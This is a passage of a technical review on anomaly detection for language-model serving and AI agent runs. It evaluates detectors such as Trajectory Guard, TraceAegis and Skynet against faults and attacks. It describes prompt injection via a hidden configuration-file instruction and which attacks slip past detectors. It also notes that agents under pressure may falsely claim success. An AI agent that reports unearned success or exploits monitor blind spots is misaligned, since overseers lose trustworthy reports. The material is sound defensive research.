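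Averages also hide faults that affect few requests. The routing error of August 2025 initially affected 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4, and 16 percent in the worst hour. Suppose 5 percent of answers to correctly routed requests are poor, compared with 20 percent for misrouted requests. The overall share of poor answers would rise from 5 to only 5.1 percent at first, and to 7.4 percent in the worst hour. With enough rated answers, an operator who separated the figures by server type would see the difference between 5 and 20 percent from the start.

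Anthropic's privacy controls limited which conversations its engineers could read. Software can count unexpected characters or misrouted requests without anyone reading a conversation. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

Anthropic also planned to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. The shop could do the same by asking its chatbot 200 questions every hour with known answers, such as the delivery charge. If the chatbot normally gets 95 percent right, the number of correct answers varies by about three from hour to hour, so a fall to 90 percent, or ten fewer correct answers, would stand out. But a fault that affects 0.8 percent of requests would affect only one or two of the 200 questions, which is within the normal variation.

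### Finding faults in the serving hardware

Hardware faults usually affect speed, which makes them easier to detect than bad answers, but only if the telemetry includes the right channels. Scheinert and colleagues tested this on a service with four copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each on its own GPU. They sent it five requests a second and injected four kinds of fault into three of the copies, 30 times per kind, for a minute each time.

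Each of 24 diagnostic methods received the time of the fault and ranked six components by how likely they were to have caused it. This tests how well a method locates a fault, not how well it detects one. The table shows how often four of the methods ranked the right component first, in percent.

| Method | Processor overload | Memory leak | Network delay | GPU throttling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSigma (metrics) | 100 | 70 | 93 | 17 |
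| CIRCA (metrics) | 40 | 80 | 70 | 20 |
| Granger with random walk (metrics) | 33 | 33 | 33 | 37 |
| TraceRCA (traces) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

NSigma, which ranks components by how many standard deviations their metrics moved, did very well on ordinary faults. On GPU throttling it was right 17 percent of the time, the same as guessing among six components. The best of the 24 methods scored 37 percent on this fault, but always naming the same one of the three affected copies would score 33 percent.

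Scheinert and colleagues throttled a GPU by cutting its power limit from 300 to 150 watts. Answers became slower, but GPU utilisation and memory use barely changed, and utilisation was the only GPU metric in the methods' input. Adding power or clock speed might have made the fault easy to locate. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the choice of telemetry than about the methods.

The two methods that used only traces did badly on every fault. They often identified the gateway, where delayed requests pile up, as the cause. Batching also breaks their assumption that a trace shows one request moving through separate services, because most of the work happens inside a single server.

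*AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, 2026) summarises TRUFFLD (2026), a system that records events inside that server, from the serving software down to the individual programs running on the GPU. TRUFFLD puts these events on a common clock and reconstructs a tree of steps for each request. A Gaussian mixture model, which describes normal behaviour as several overlapping bell curves, scores each step. Like scoring by the nearest of several centres, this can catch a duration that falls between two normal groups. A language model then examines the tree and labels the anomalous steps.

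The test used Qwen3-8B on clusters of several GPU machines. Sisodia calls the detection of anomalous steps "near-perfect" but gives no score or false alarm rate, so the result is hard to compare with others.

*Kunlun Anomaly Troubleshooter* (2025) looks for anomalies in traces by comparing how long the same operation takes across parallel workers and across repeated executions within one worker. If one of eight workers is slow, the other seven provide a current baseline even when traffic has changed since last week. But if all eight have the same fault, the comparison between workers won't reveal it.

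### Unveil and classical detectors

Cloud companies are further restricted because they own the machines but can't see inside their customers' software. Unveil, the system in *Seeing is believing* (Chen, Chien and colleagues, 2026), therefore uses only telemetry from the host machine to look for faults that slow a job without crashing it.

Unveil samples about 400 metrics every 100 milliseconds. Every second, it computes statistics such as each metric's mean, variance and trend over the last three seconds. Short windows matter because anomalies in language-model serving are often brief, according to *LatencyPrism* (2026), and AlerTiger's two-day filter would discard brief ones.

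Three classical detectors compare each window with all earlier ones from the same job: the average z-score, the Mahalanobis distance and an isolation forest. If at least two flag a window, Unveil takes the three kinds of metric that deviated most and compares them with the fingerprints of known faults. A match can automatically start a repair script.

Chen and colleagues tested Unveil on two large language models. With GPUs throttled to 100 watts, Llama-3.1-70B produced 7 percent fewer tokens per second, and its 95th-percentile time to first token (TTFT) rose to 2.3 times the normal value. Unveil detected this within 34 seconds. With Qwen3-235B, fragmented memory raised the 95th-percentile TTFT by a factor of 1.7 but left throughput and time per output token unchanged, so an operator tracking only throughput would have missed the problem. Unveil detected it in 31 seconds.

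Unveil was also compared with Prodigy, which uses an autoencoder trained on healthy telemetry. The test fault, a process placed on the wrong part of a machine, made a training job take 10.5 percent longer. Unveil identified the fault, while Prodigy's reconstruction error exceeded its threshold for more than half of the healthy data. But Prodigy had only one healthy run to learn from, so the result mostly shows that learned detectors can fail when clean training data are scarce.

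Unveil's false alarm rate is unclear. Each of its detectors flags roughly the most unusual 1 percent of windows, which is about 860 a day even on a healthy machine. The two-out-of-three vote reduces this number, and no flagged window from the healthy runs matched a known fingerprint. But Chen and colleagues lack labels for individual windows, so they can't report ordinary precision and recall. They also acknowledge that Unveil may miss a fault that is present from the start and never varies.

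Simple detectors with well-chosen channels look like the sensible first choice for hardware faults like these. But they would not have found most of Anthropic's quality problems, because a server can produce a bad answer using the same power and memory as a good one.

### Model updates and changing topics

Every model update can change what is normal. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor, so answers may get longer as soon as a service switches to it. New instructions and reasoning settings have similar effects. Operators should record the model version, instructions and settings with every request so that they can match an alert to a release.

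After a model update, the old threshold may no longer be valid, and there is no history to compute a new one from. AlerTiger doesn't check a series until the series has 14 days of data, so it can't detect faults in a new model's first two weeks, when release faults are most likely to appear.

A partial solution is to give the new version a small share of traffic and compare it with the old version over the same hours, so that both get a similar mix of customers. If the shop sends 5 percent of its noon traffic to a new model, that model answers 900 questions in an hour. At a refusal rate of 2 percent, about 18 refusals are normal, give or take four. A rise to 3 percent would mean 27 refusals, which is suspicious but not conclusive, so the comparison should run for several hours.

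Topics can shift the baseline without any release. If topic $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the questions and the model refuses a share $r_k$ of those, the overall refusal rate is

$$r = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

Suppose a chatbot refuses 1 percent of questions about orders and 10 percent of questions about food supplements, because some of the latter ask for medical advice. If 10 percent of all questions are about supplements and the rest are about orders, the overall refusal rate is 1.9 percent. If an advertising campaign raises the share of supplement questions to 30 percent, the overall rate rises to 3.7 percent and exceeds its usual upper limit of 3 percent, although the refusal rate for each kind of question has not changed.

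The operator can cluster the prompt embeddings into approximate topics and track the refusal rate within each one. Recomputing the overall rate with the old topic shares gives 1.9 percent again, which shows that the customers changed and the model didn't. The text encoder has to stay the same throughout. Replacing it changes every embedding, so the operator would have to re-embed the stored examples of normal prompts.

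## Representing the run of an AI agent

Suppose the shop lets its chatbot look up orders and issue refunds, which makes it an agent. In each run, it calls a tool, uses the result to choose its next step, and continues until it marks the task as finished. Hourly averages reveal little about whether a single run went wrong, so the detector needs a representation of each run.

### What a run leaves in the telemetry

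OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define a common format for recording a run as a trace with three main kinds of span. An `invoke_agent` span covers the whole run, a `chat` span covers one call to the language model, and an `execute_tool` span covers one use of a tool.

Suppose a customer writes that her new kettle arrived broken. The agent finds her order, refunds it and tells her so. With invented figures, the trace might look like this:

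| Span | Recorded by default | Recorded only if the operator opts in |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` refunds | 4.0 seconds, 2,100 tokens in, 130 out | The customer's message and the final answer |
| `chat` | 1.0 seconds, 600 tokens in, 30 out | A request to find the order |
| `execute_tool` find_order | 0.2 seconds | The customer's email address; order 5512, a kettle for $30 |
| `chat` | 1.1 seconds, 700 tokens in, 40 out | A request to refund the order |
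| `execute_tool` issue_refund | 0.5 seconds | Order 5512, $30; refund accepted |
| `chat` | 1.2 seconds, 800 tokens in, 60 out | A message about the refund |

The input grows with each call because it includes the earlier conversation and tool results. If the agent had refunded order 5521, which belongs to someone else, only the last column would show it. OpenTelemetry advises against recording that content by default because it is often large and sensitive. For production systems, it suggests keeping the content in separate storage with its own access rules and putting a reference on the span. A detector that needs the text then also needs access to that storage.

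The format is still changing. OpenTelemetry labels it "Development" and moved it to a separate repository in June 2026. Wang (2026), writing for the software vendor TrueFoundry, found no official release there as of August 21. Operators should store the format's version with the data, because a renamed field can look like a tool that has stopped working.

Systems with several agents may also record a single run in several separate logs. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system in which five agents each write their own log. To follow one request, an engineer has to join the logs of all the agents it reached. Passing a shared trace identifier from agent to agent would make this unnecessary.

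### Length, text, branches and late errors

Unlike a window of server metrics, which always has the same number of rows and columns, an agent's run varies in length because the agent decides at each step whether to continue. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, point out that a run's length, token use and path are not known in advance. The same input can also lead to different behaviour each time. One refund may take two tool calls and the next may take nine, even though both customers receive the correct amount.

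Most of the information about what the agent did is in free text. A tool argument, for example, can be an order number, a paragraph or a program. A detector must turn this text into numbers before it can compare two runs.

A run can also branch when an agent hands parts of its task to other agents, whose steps are nested inside its own or happen at the same time. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to operate agents, describes agents that flood one another with messages and agents that keep delegating a task until they hit a limit. These failures should be relatively easy to detect, since the number of calls and tokens rises sharply.

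Errors that surface late are much harder to detect. If the order lookup returns another customer's kettle order, the refund tool still works normally and the agent still writes a polite message. The mistake may not be found until someone checks the accounts. Completing a run doesn't mean it succeeded, either. Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that finishes a program that turns out to have bugs. The agent's own report isn't reliable evidence of success, since Steinder and Franke warn that capable agents under pressure may claim a success they haven't achieved.

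Wang and colleagues define an anomaly as anything that disrupts a task or prevents its completion. The definition includes failures that a detector would classify as normal, such as an agent misreading the refund policy in every run.

### Four representations of the same run

The simplest representation uses metadata alone, such as which tools the agent called, how often, and how long the responses were. It works with the default telemetry, but it can't distinguish a refund for order 5512 from one for order 5521.

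To include the text, a detector can pass each step through a ready-made text encoder and average the results. For a run of $n$ steps with embeddings $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the run's embedding is

$$\bar{z} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i$$

Averaging the step vectors gives every run a vector of the same length, but it dilutes a single strange step. If one step in a run of 50 changes, the average moves by only 2 percent of the difference. The average also ignores order, so a refund before the lookup gives the same vector as a refund after it. Including the largest value of each coordinate across the steps, as TS2Vec does for windows, can make a single strange step more visible, but it doesn't restore the order.

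A recurrent network reads the steps in sequence and updates a vector after each one, so order can affect the result. Its weakness is that the final vector has a fixed size, however long the run.

A graph represents each tool call as a node and links related calls. Some links join consecutive calls, and others show data flow, where the output of one call reappears in the input of a later one. If a lookup returns order 5512 and the agent refunds order 5521, the data-flow link between the lookup and the refund should be missing. A graph neural network updates each node's vector with information from its neighbours.

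The table shows which of three faults each representation could reveal in principle.

| Representation | Forty repeated lookups | Refund before lookup | Refund for the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata as counts | Yes | No | No |
| Averaged embedding | Yes | No | Faintly |
| Ordered sequence | Yes | Yes | If the encoder retains the number |
| Graph | Yes | If links have a direction | Through the missing link |

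### Trajectory Guard

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, January 2026) compared averaging the steps of a run with representing them as an ordered sequence. Its normal runs came from two public collections, Galileo, which lists an agent's steps as plain-language commands in fields such as banking and telecoms, and AgentAlign, which lists them as structured tool calls. Together they supplied 5,752 runs for training and 1,015 for validation.

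Advani used GPT-5 to make synthetic anomalies by inserting one to three unsuitable steps into normal runs. In one telecoms example, the agent was supposed to check roaming charges, add international calling, upgrade a phone and move a landline number. The inserted steps were a search for new applications to download and a check for tower maintenance, which are unsuitable here but could be reasonable in another task.

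Trajectory Guard turns the description of the task into an embedding $v_t$ and the sequence of steps into an embedding $v_s$, each with 128 numbers. A decoder then tries to rebuild the steps from $v_s$. With $v_{s'}$ as the embedding of a run for some other task and $d$ as the distance between embeddings, the loss is

$$L = \max\big(d(v_t, v_s) - d(v_t, v_{s'}) + 1,\; 0\big) + 0.5\, L_{\text{rec}}$$

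The first part is a contrastive loss that places a task closer to its own run than to the other runs in the batch. It should help detect a sensible plan for the wrong task. The second part, $L_{\text{rec}}$, is the reconstruction error, which should be high for steps that don't follow one another normally.

The test on the two collections used 1,000 normal runs and 836 altered ones. The first three detectors in the table worked on averaged embeddings without training on the task descriptions, and the last two were language models asked to judge each run. The row for flagging every run was calculated from the size of the test set.

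| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Flagging every run | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The isolation forest and the support vector machine did worse than simply flagging everything as an anomaly. Their precision was no higher than the share of anomalies in the test, so an alert did not make an anomaly more likely. The variational autoencoder, a probabilistic relative of the autoencoder, did better but missed 43 percent of the anomalies.

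Advani also trained the model with each part of the loss alone. On the validation set, F1 was 0.82 with the contrastive loss, 0.75 with the reconstruction loss and 0.92 with both. An earlier version of the detector, which matched tasks to runs without using the order of the steps, also reached about 0.82. This suggests that an encoder that reads the steps in order adds little unless the reconstruction loss trains it to use that order, though Advani doesn't compare the two versions directly.

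Trajectory Guard takes 32 milliseconds per run on a graphics card and 161 on an ordinary processor, compared with 557 to 735 for the language models that Advani called over the internet. The speed matters if the detector has to approve a plan before the agent carries it out. For checking finished runs, half a second is rarely a problem, and the best of the language models, though now old, was more accurate than Trajectory Guard.

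The results depend heavily on the synthetic anomalies. Advani chose the alert threshold to maximise F1 on anomalies that GPT-5 had made in the same way as those in the test. Inserting steps also makes a run longer, by two steps in both of the paper's examples. Since Trajectory Guard's reconstruction error rises with length even for normal runs, some of its success may come from detecting longer runs.

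This rise also makes the detector worse on long runs. F1 fell from 0.96 for runs of 2 to 5 steps to 0.87 for runs of 11 or more, where precision also fell. Advani attributes the decline to the fixed size of the embedding, which has to hold everything the decoder needs. An agent that works for hours may take hundreds of steps, far beyond the range where the detector did well. Setting a separate threshold for each range of lengths might remove some false alarms, but it wouldn't recover information that the embedding has lost.

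Advani tested whether the results carry over to other failures using two outside collections. Trajectory Guard flagged 86 percent of 3,802 attacked runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92 percent of 184 failed runs from Who&When, a collection of logs from multi-agent systems. Neither test set contained normal runs, so these figures don't measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged everything would score 100 percent on both. This is a serious gap because a detector trained on Galileo and AgentAlign might flag any run from another source. Advani could have checked for this with the normal runs in RAS-Eval.

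The published precision and recall on the original collections imply a false alarm rate of about 5 percent. In the earlier example of a company with 100,000 runs a day, 10 of them anomalous, this would mean about 5,000 false alarms and nine correct alerts a day.

### TraceAegis and the order of tool calls

Trajectory Guard requires the task description, which an operator may not have, for example when an outside supplier runs the agent and keeps its prompts confidential. *TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses only the inputs, outputs and order of the tool calls. A gateway between the agent and its tools can record all of these without access to the model.

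TraceAegis builds a description of normal runs in two stages, without learning an embedding. The paper illustrates this with a clinic's agent, which looks up valid symptom keywords, uses a second tool to find which departments the patient should visit, then gets a checklist from each department.

The first stage sorts the tools into levels according to how early they appear in normal runs. The keyword tool is on the first level, the recommendation tool on the second and all the departments on the third. The order of tools on the same level doesn't matter, so a visit to orthopaedics and then psychiatry is equivalent to the reverse. TraceAegis splits a run that visits both into two shorter paths, one ending in orthopaedics and one in psychiatry, so it doesn't need examples of every combination of departments.

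In the second stage, a language model writes a rule for each path. For example, if knee pain and arm pain led to orthopaedics in the runs, the rule lists both symptoms as reasons to go there.

TraceAegis raises an alert if a new run contains a previously unseen path. If there are none, a language model checks whether the run's contents fit the rules. For example, sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would pass the path check but fail the rule check.

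Liu and colleagues tested this on the clinic agent and an agent that submits purchase requests. They collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each agent. Half of the abnormal runs used an unseen sequence of tools, and the other half used a familiar sequence with the wrong contents. The table compares the F1 scores of TraceAegis with those of the same language models judging runs on their own.

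| Language model | Clinic, alone | Clinic, TraceAegis | Purchasing, alone | Purchasing, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |

In the purchasing test, TraceAegis caught all 150 unseen sequences with every language model. It caught at most 130 of the 150 familiar sequences with wrong contents, and only 64 with Gemma, so detecting wrong contents depends much more on the model.

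The levels mattered more than the rules. Without the levels, F1 on the clinic agent fell from 0.948 to 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B, well below the model's score on its own. The rules then mixed several departments together, and one example left out the visit to oncology. Removing the rules but keeping the levels reduced F1 only to 0.892.

The published scores imply that TraceAegis, with either of the two stronger models, flagged between 3 and 8 percent of normal runs, which is too many for a busy service. The agents in the test also suit the method unusually well because they follow a fixed workflow. A coding agent, by contrast, alternates between editing a file and testing it. When a normal run returns to an earlier tool, the published algorithm moves every tool in between to the same level, so it would put editing and testing on one level and ignore their order.

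Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities while an internal team attacked the agent. In one attack, instructions hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before checking the code in operation. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 changes of this kind to the order of the agent's steps. Liu and colleagues report this as 94.3 percent accuracy, but it is recall, and they give no false alarm rate.

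### Content and metadata in tool-call traffic

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, May 2026) compares three of these representations: metadata, averaged embeddings and graphs. It uses the normal runs in RAS-Eval that Trajectory Guard's test left out. After removing runs without tool calls, Zavrak had 605 normal runs and 3,797 attacked ones, covering 80 tasks. In 82 percent of the attacked runs, the attacker had changed both the inputs and the outputs of the agent's tools, and in the rest only one of the two.

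The metadata consisted of the tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of its inputs, which is a number computed from the text but unrelated to its meaning. The content features were embeddings of the inputs and outputs, made with the same ready-made text encoder that Advani used. All the classifiers were trained on labelled attacks, so the scores show how much information each representation contains, not what a detector could learn from unlabelled telemetry.

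| Representation | Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, metadata only | GraphSAGE | 0.640 |
| Graph, content | GraphSAGE | 0.917 |
| Graph, content | GCN | 0.902 |
| Graph, content | GAT | 0.891 |
| Average and maximum, content | Small neural network | 0.896 |
| Average and maximum, content | Logistic regression | 0.917 |
| Average and maximum, content | XGBoost | 0.975 |

Content made a large difference, since an attacker who swaps a file path or falsifies a response leaves the names and number of tool calls nearly unchanged. This conflicts with privacy, because OpenTelemetry recommends leaving content out by default. However, Zavrak's metadata lacks durations, token counts and error codes, all of which the default telemetry can include, so metadata might do better than 0.640.

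The three graph networks scored about the same as a network with no links between calls, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, beat them all using only the average and maximum. The graphs may have been too crude to help. Both kinds of link run in both directions, so reversing a run leaves the links between consecutive calls unchanged. One rule for data flow requires a word of at least five characters to reappear, so it wouldn't link two calls that share only a bare four-digit order number.

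Advani argues that off-the-shelf detectors fail because averaging dilutes the anomalous steps until the run looks normal. XGBoost's result also complicates this explanation, since averages and maxima together retained enough information in Zavrak's data for an AUROC of 0.975. The maxima may have helped, and an attack on both inputs and outputs probably changes the text more than one misplaced step does. But labels probably account for much of the difference. A classifier trained with labels can learn which few of the 1,536 numbers matter, while an isolation forest treats all of them equally.

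### How the split between training and test changes the score

Zavrak also measured how much the results depend on the evaluation protocol. A random split puts runs of the same task into both the training and test data. Each task tends to use its own tools, so a classifier can identify the task and predict the label from that task's training runs. Keeping all runs of a task on one side of the split instead tests the classifier on tasks absent from the training data.

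| Features | Random split | Separate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

A detector based on metadata seems adequate under the random split but loses most of its performance on new tasks. A random split might be acceptable to an operator whose agent repeats the same few tasks, but it would be misleading for an agent that takes on whatever customers ask.

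Even with separate tasks, a classifier could use the identity of the language model as a shortcut, because all the attacked runs came from glm-4-flash while the normal runs came from eight models. Zavrak checked that the metadata couldn't identify the model, but the embeddings might still capture how it writes tool inputs. XGBoost's score of 0.975 could therefore partly reflect recognition of glm-4-flash.

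Results were worse on a second benchmark, ATBench, which has 502 normal runs, 497 attacked runs and more than 2,000 different tools. Each run typically has only two or three tool calls. Even with a random split, the best AUROC was 0.784, from a random forest. On a mixture of sources, XGBoost reached 0.986, but 832 of the normal runs came from a collection with no attacks, so the classifier could have scored well partly by recognising the source.

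Detection also depended on the type of attack. In one test on RAS-Eval, GraphSAGE detected 87 percent of attacks that changed both inputs and outputs, and 82 percent of those that changed outputs alone. It detected only 37 percent of the 57 attacks that changed inputs alone. Replacing one file path or document number with another barely changes the embedding of the text. The refund for order 5521 is the same kind of change. A simple rule that compares the order's owner with the customer would catch it far more reliably than any of these representations.

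Zavrak also tried pretraining on the normal runs with contrastive learning before training with labels. Each positive pair was two copies of the same graph, each with a fifth of its features masked and a fifth of its links removed. With 10 percent of the labels, pretraining gave an AUROC of 0.686 on RAS-Eval, compared with 0.800 for training from scratch. With all the labels, the results were nearly equal, at 0.939 with pretraining and 0.944 from scratch. Removing links at random may be a poor way to make positive pairs here, because it teaches the encoder to ignore a missing data-flow link, which is one of the few signs of a refund for the wrong order.

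## Positive and negative examples built from agent runs

Adding random noise to a metric is a reasonable way to make positive pairs. A latency of 3.1 seconds means much the same as one of 3.0, so the encoder learns to ignore unimportant differences. But an agent's run consists mostly of names, identifiers and links between steps, and a small random change to one of these can completely alter the meaning.

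In the run where the shop's agent refunds order 5512, adding 1 to the order number gives someone else's order. Swapping two neighbouring steps is harmless when the agent reads the refund policy and then finds the order, but not when it finds the order and then pays the refund.

Deleting links at random, as in Zavrak's pretraining experiment, is also risky. If each copy of a run loses a fifth of its links, any given link is missing from exactly one of the two copies in 32 percent of pairs (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Training on those pairs makes the encoder ignore that link's absence.

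Random changes also make poor negatives, because many produce runs that no agent would. In a shuffled run, for example, the agent might thank the customer before she has written. An encoder can separate such a run from a normal one without learning anything about realistic faults. Exaggerated synthetic anomalies, discussed earlier, have the same problem.

### Skynet's four regularities

*SKYNET* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces random changes with edits based on how agents normally work. Its detector, Skynet, trains only on normal runs and turns each run into a graph whose nodes are steps. Each node records the agent's role, the kind of action, the tool and whether the step succeeded. Links show which step came next, which agent delegated a task, and which step used another's output.

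The edits follow four regularities that Zhang and colleagues expect of normal runs:

- Role: each agent does the work it is responsible for.
- Provenance: information comes from the expected sources, and untrusted text doesn't gain influence over important actions.
- Dependency: each step comes after the steps it needs, and every delegated task reports back.
- Stability: retries and loops stay within limits.

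A positive example keeps all four regularities (role, provenance, dependency and stability). Skynet makes positives by hiding or rewording unimportant content, rearranging steps in ways that don't affect the task, and cutting off the end of a run. A negative example breaks exactly one regularity, using the smallest edit that still looks plausible. According to Zhang and colleagues, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, often breaks role or provenance. They also report that planning errors tend to break dependency and that runaway retries break stability.

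### All the pairs for one refund

Suppose the shop divides the refund work among three agents. A coordinator talks to the customer, a records agent can only read data, and a refunds agent can pay out money. The broken kettle then produces this run:

| Step | Agent | Action | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator | Plans the work | Customer's message |
| 2 | Records | Finds order 5512, a kettle for $30 | Step 1 |
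| 3 | Records | Reads the refund policy | Step 1 |
| 4 | Coordinator | Asks the refunds agent for a refund | Steps 2 and 3 |
| 5 | Refunds | Pays $30 for order 5512 | Steps 2 and 4 |
| 6 | Refunds | Reports that the payment went through | Step 5 |
| 7 | Coordinator | Tells the customer | Step 6 |

Applying Skynet's rules gives three positives and four negatives:

| Example | Edit | Regularity broken |
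|---|---|---|
| Positive | Reword the coordinator's plan | None |
| Positive | Read the policy before finding the order | None |
| Positive | Stop after step 3 | None |
| Negative | The coordinator asks the records agent for the refund, and that agent does steps 5 and 6 | Role |
| Negative | Step 5 takes the amount from the customer's message instead of the order | Provenance |
| Negative | The link from step 6 to step 7 is missing, so the coordinator answers without the report | Dependency |
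| Negative | Step 2 happens twelve times | Stability |

Breaking one regularity at a time is harder than it looks. The role edit changes three steps. Giving only step 5 to the records agent would be a smaller change, but the refunds agent would then never act on the coordinator's request, which arguably breaks dependency too.

Cutting off a run can also produce something close to a negative. If the run stops after step 5, the refunds agent hasn't reported back yet. The report is also missing in the dependency negative, but there the coordinator answers the customer anyway. An encoder that learns this distinction can monitor runs in progress without treating every unfinished task as a fault.

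### Two encoders and 150 centres

Skynet has two encoders, both graph neural networks. The semantic encoder uses roles, action types, tools, outcomes and link types. The structural encoder uses only the shape of the graph, including how many links a step has, how far it is from the start and end of the run, and how many later steps depend on it. Zhang and colleagues separate the two because some faults change what the agents do, while others change only how the steps connect.

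Neither list of inputs includes free text or order numbers. A refund for order 5521 would therefore look normal to both encoders unless the software that builds the graph detected that the number didn't come from the lookup.

Each encoder trains with InfoNCE, and the total loss is 0.6 times the semantic loss plus 0.4 times the structural loss. The negatives are the edited copies of the anchor and the positives of every other run in the batch. In a batch of 64, with one edit per regularity, an anchor has 4 edited negatives and 63 from other normal runs. Zhang and colleagues include the other normal runs to prevent the embeddings from collapsing, but two ordinary refunds in the same batch then form a false negative pair.

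After training, k-means clustering sorts the 4,494 normal training runs into 150 groups of about 30 runs each. Write $h$ and $t$ for a run's semantic and structural embeddings, and $h_k$ and $t_k$ for the centre of group $k$. The anomaly score is the squared distance to the nearest centre, with structure weighted slightly more:

$$s = \min_k \left( \lVert h - h_k \rVert^2 + 1.2\, \lVert t - t_k \rVert^2 \right)$$

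Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at a high quantile of the training runs' scores. Using their 562 normal validation runs instead would have been safer.

Skynet takes 81 milliseconds on average to score a finished run. It can also score a run after every step, which took about a tenth of a second at step 20. But a normal run then has many chances to trigger a false alarm. The last score is the score of the finished run, so the false alarm rate per run can't be lower than with a single check at the end, and will probably be higher.

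### Detection results and the comparison with Guardian

The test used 562 further normal runs and 808 anomalies from three public collections. Agent-SafetyBench supplied 111 runs from safety tests with hostile inputs. AgentErrorBench, introduced in *AgentDebug*, supplied 200 ordinary failures. The other 497 came from *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which was built to cover both attacks and the agents' own mistakes. The table gives recall in percent.

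| Detector | Agent-SafetyBench | AgentErrorBench | ATBench | False alarms in 562 normal runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet | 100 | 100 | 82.7 | 5 (0.89%) |
| Guardian | 100 | 100 | 18.3 | 1 (0.18%) |
| F-GAE | 99.1 | 98.5 | 84.3 | 12 (2.14%) |
| TraceAegis | 96.4 | 94.5 | 34.6 | 19 (3.38%) |
| TopoGCL | 98.2 | 86.0 | 12.9 | 27 (4.80%) |
| CoLA | 100 | 7.0 | 50.3 | 33 (5.87%) |

Guardian raised fewer false alarms than Skynet on two of the three collections, with the same perfect recall. Zhou, Wang and Yang designed Guardian for groups of agents that discuss a question over several rounds (*GUARDIAN*, 2025). It represents the discussion as a graph in which each node is one agent's response in one round, and a text encoder turns each response into an embedding. An autoencoder then reconstructs both the responses and the links between agents, and a large error marks a response as anomalous.

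Guardian's poor result on ATBench may be weak evidence about the original method. Zhang and colleagues gave all the competing detectors the same graphs and removed raw text from the graph-based detectors' inputs. If this included Guardian, it lost the information it was designed to use. Each competitor also set its own threshold, and Guardian's was evidently strict. The paper's ROC curves, which compare detectors at equal false alarm rates, do show Skynet ahead when that rate is low.

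F-GAE, a graph autoencoder, caught 419 of the ATBench anomalies and Skynet caught 411, but F-GAE raised more than twice as many false alarms. The paper reports a recall of 86.9 percent for F-GAE across all 808 anomalies, but F-GAE's results on the separate collections give an overall recall of 89.9 percent, slightly above Skynet's 89.4 percent.

Five false alarms in 562 runs are too few to measure the rate precisely. The exact 95 percent confidence interval is 0.3 to 2.1 percent, so a company with 100,000 normal runs a day could expect between 300 and 2,100 false alarms a day. Zhang and colleagues describe the rate as below 1 percent, but showing this with an observed rate of 0.89 percent would require about 28,000 normal runs. Guardian's lead is also uncertain, because its single false alarm is compatible with a true rate of up to 1 percent.

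### What the ablations support

Zhang and colleagues also tested Skynet with one component missing at a time. These results come from a separate training run on the same data. The table shows recall on all 808 anomalies.

| Version | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full Skynet, main test | 89.4% | 0.89% |
| Full Skynet, separate run | 94.8% | 0.71% |
| No structural encoder | 90.6% | 0.89% |
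| No edited negatives | 90.7% | 1.07% |
| No workflow-aware augmentation | 93.5% | 0.98% |
| One centre instead of 150 | 65.6% | 0.71% |

The full detector's recall differs by 5.4 points between the two runs. Only the switch to one centre had a larger effect. The smaller differences could come from randomness in training, and repeating each version with several random seeds would show whether they do.

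The large drop with one centre fits the earlier argument against using a single mean to describe varied normal behaviour. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the variety of normal runs, but Skynet's training may be part of the cause, because it uses other normal runs as negatives and so pushes normal embeddings apart.

In the published table, removing the edited negatives lowered recall by 4.1 points, or 33 anomalies, and removing the workflow-aware augmentation lowered it by 1.3 points. The table doesn't support the paper's much stronger claim that replacing the edited negatives with random graph changes "collapses recall" on subtle attacks and ordinary failures. The 200 failures from AgentErrorBench make up a quarter of all the anomalies, so a collapse on those would have lowered overall recall far more. The table doesn't separate results by type, so recall may still have collapsed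 on one small group of attacks.

The effect on false alarms is just as uncertain. Without edited negatives, the rate rose by half, but only from four false alarms to six. Breaking one regularity at a time is sensible, but these results are weak evidence that it works better than random changes.

### Normal runs and anomalies from different sources

A more serious problem is that none of Skynet's normal runs come from the collections that supplied its anomalies. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) gathered the normal runs in *Trial and Error* as examples of good behaviour for training agents. The runs cover three simulated environments: WebShop for online shopping, ScienceWorld for school science experiments and ALFWorld for household tasks. People, search algorithms and GPT-4 produced the actions, and GPT-4 wrote the accompanying reasoning.

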